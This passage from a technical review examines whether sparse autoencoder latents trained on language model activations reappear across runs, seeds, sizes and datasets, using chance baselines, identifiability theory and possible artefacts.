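A fixed cut-off therefore exceeds chance by different amounts in different layers. A similarity of 0.45 would be five times the chance level if the directions fill the whole space, but close to the chance level if they fill only 100 dimensions. The usual cut-off of 0.7 is above the chance level in both cases. Chance matches would reach it only if nearly all the directions lay in about 30 dimensions or fewer.

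### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting values. The two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

The similarities split the latents into shared ones, which had close partners, and "orphans", whose assigned partners were mostly unrelated to them. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best match among 32,768 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.15, so chance can't explain the shared latents.

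With nine runs instead of two, about 35% of the latents in an average run still had no match in any of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs that penalize the sum of the latent values, as in the original design, had more latents in common across runs than TopK SAEs did.

Many orphans had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

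### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. All the runs used the same activations in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. If X of them did, the estimated reappearance probability is

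p̂ = X/95

The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Around 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen stable or unstable latents and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They switched off four times as many unstable latents, because these were active less often, but switching off the stable ones still worsened the reconstruction much more. The network's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when they put the altered reconstructions into it.

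Unstable and stable latents also had different descriptions. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. Typical examples are "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" for an unstable latent and "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions" for a stable one.

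These differences are consistent with stable latents being the network's own features, but they do not prove it. Almost every run will produce a latent for a direction that greatly reduces the training loss, whatever the reason for the reduction. Stability and importance for reconstruction may therefore have the same cause.

More training did not remove the instability. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The type of SAE made more difference, as these results for 16,384 latents on GPT-2 show:

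| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Choosing an SAE by stability alone could therefore favour a less accurate one.

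Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of cut-offs, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, although many still had high-scoring descriptions. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, while the description score did not. This is the best evidence here that reappearance depends on something the network learned. However, the random network's activations also have a different covariance, so a control using Gaussian data with the same covariance as the trained network's activations would still be useful.

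### The subspace can recur when the directions do not

The unstable latents from different runs tended to lie in a shared subspace rather than being scattered at random. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents, then measured how much of another SAE's unstable decoder directions lay in that subspace. The subspace from one run described the other run's latents almost as well as its own.

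Like rotated factors, unstable latents may be different choices of axes in a shared space. If so, the latents from two runs will not match one by one, even though the spaces they span largely agree.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. For the other 20, they recovered the plane much better than the individual features, whose latents reappeared only about 25% of the time. That is no better than chance, because a random direction in the plane has a 25% chance of reaching a similarity of 0.7 with a given latent there.

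The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because its shared subspace is large. The unstable latents effectively filled 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction. All the runs also used activations with the same covariance, which could lead their latents to occupy the same high-variance subspace even if the activations had no sparse features. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not show that every unstable latent arises from a free choice of axes.

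### When sparsity fixes the axes

Sparsity can remove the freedom to rotate. If every activation contains only one feature, the activations lie on separate lines through the origin, one per feature. Any dictionary that reconstructs each activation with one latent must use those same lines.

When two features are active at a time, activations that contain features A and B lie on one plane, and those that contain A and C lie on another. The planes meet in a single line, which is the direction of A. But if A and B are always active together, the activations determine only the plane that contains both, and many pairs of directions in that plane fit equally well. Sparsity therefore identifies a feature only if the feature occurs in different combinations.

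The dictionary also has to give each sparse combination a distinct activation. Whether it does depends on its spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark is greater than 2m, any list with at most m active features is unique. The three directions at 120 degrees used earlier have a spark of three, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for one active feature but not for two. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions almost always have a spark of 2,305, so 160 active features would easily satisfy the condition.

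*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that under this condition, enough varied samples determine both the dictionary and the lists, apart from order and scale. If the samples are random, k + 1 for every possible combination of k features are enough. With 16 features and three active at a time, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 samples are enough. With 73,728 features and 160 active, the same calculation gives about 10⁴⁹⁶ samples. Fewer may also be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for an SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

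In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to TopK SAEs and argue that researchers should make agreement between runs a standard measure of quality. Their guarantee requires perfect reconstruction, which SAEs on language models do not achieve. They still found good agreement between TopK SAEs on a language model, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents.

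They also tested SAEs on 16 artificial features in eight dimensions. The average similarity to the true features was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard SAE, and agreement between runs closely tracked this similarity. But two random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.6 in eight dimensions, because the measure ignores signs and pairs each direction with a similar one. The standard SAE therefore did little better than chance.

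A dictionary does not always determine which latents are active, as the three directions at 120 degrees showed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that two SAEs can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well, yet activate different latents on the same input. A researcher should therefore compare when latents are active as well as their directions. The paper also shows that the latent values become nearly unique if, among other conditions, the directions that the SAE uses together are close enough to perpendicular.

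### Which features should recur

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed features. They prove that if these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary with the same number of features can reproduce every activation as sparsely. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

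They also consider SAEs that are too small to contain every feature. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all features outside the m most common. A well-trained SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant C. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks, so the theory guarantees progressively rarer features while keeping the common ones. The result requires a suitable number of active latents and features that are not always active together.

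The theory predicts that SAEs of different sizes and SAEs trained on different texts will share features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. At a cut-off of 0.7, about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

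Agreement across texts is stronger evidence than agreement across random seeds, because it rules out features that depend on one text collection. The comparison with principal components is less convincing, because components with nearly equal variance can rotate into one another after a small change in the data, which makes them easy to beat on this test.

Comparing directions can also miss features that agree. Suppose that feature B, such as "jazz", is active only when the more general feature A, "music", is active. If their directions are a and b and their values are z and w, then

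za + wb = (z + λw)a + w(b − λa)

for any positive λ. The right-hand side uses a different direction for "jazz", but both features are active on exactly the same inputs as before. Two runs can therefore find the same feature with noticeably different decoder directions.

### How artefacts recur

Principal components are the simplest example of why reappearance is not enough. With millions of rows from the same source, two random halves of the data will give almost identical leading components, provided their eigenvalues are distinct. The congruence between matching components will be close to 1, yet each component may still be a mixture of several factors. The same mixture reappears because both halves have nearly the same covariance.

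SAEs trained from different seeds can make the same mistake, such as mixing correlated features when too few latents are active. Peng and colleagues found that one latent in their 4,096-latent SAE responded both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers film franchise. Their largest SAE had separate latents for these. A second run of the small SAE might well learn the same combination, so varying the dictionary size tests for this problem better than changing the seed.

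Shared starting values are a more direct source of false agreement. Suppose two SAEs start from the same decoder directions, and each direction ends with a similarity of c to its start. If the two runs move a direction in unrelated ways, its two final versions still have a similarity of c² to each other. For c = 0.85 this is 0.72, enough to pass the usual cut-off even though the runs have learned nothing in common. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions can stay close to their starting values through most of the improvement in reconstruction.

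Shared random seeds have probably affected published comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They concluded that another group's success in matching features between layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this shared seed.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. It shows three pairs of matched latents, and in two of them both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. With at least 16,384 positions, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random values. The SAEs may therefore agree partly because they started from the same random values.

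### Why real features can fail to recur

A real feature can be missing from a second run because the SAE was trained on too little data. Ghosh and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B, 2% of a BatchTopK SAE's latents matched the 500-million-token reference after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with far fewer tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its individual latents stabilize.

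Rarity is a more lasting obstacle. SAEs missed the rarer planted features in artificial data, and Paulo and Belrose similarly found that the least frequently active latents were the ones no other run shared.

Suppose a network has 100,000 equally rare features and each SAE has room for 10,000 of them. If each run finds a random tenth of the features, a feature found in one run has a 10% chance of appearing in any given other run. In a study with nine runs, that feature would be missing from all eight others 43% of the time.

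Even one close match would be far above the chance level for random directions. The reappearance probability therefore measures how reliably training finds a direction rather than how likely that direction is to be real.
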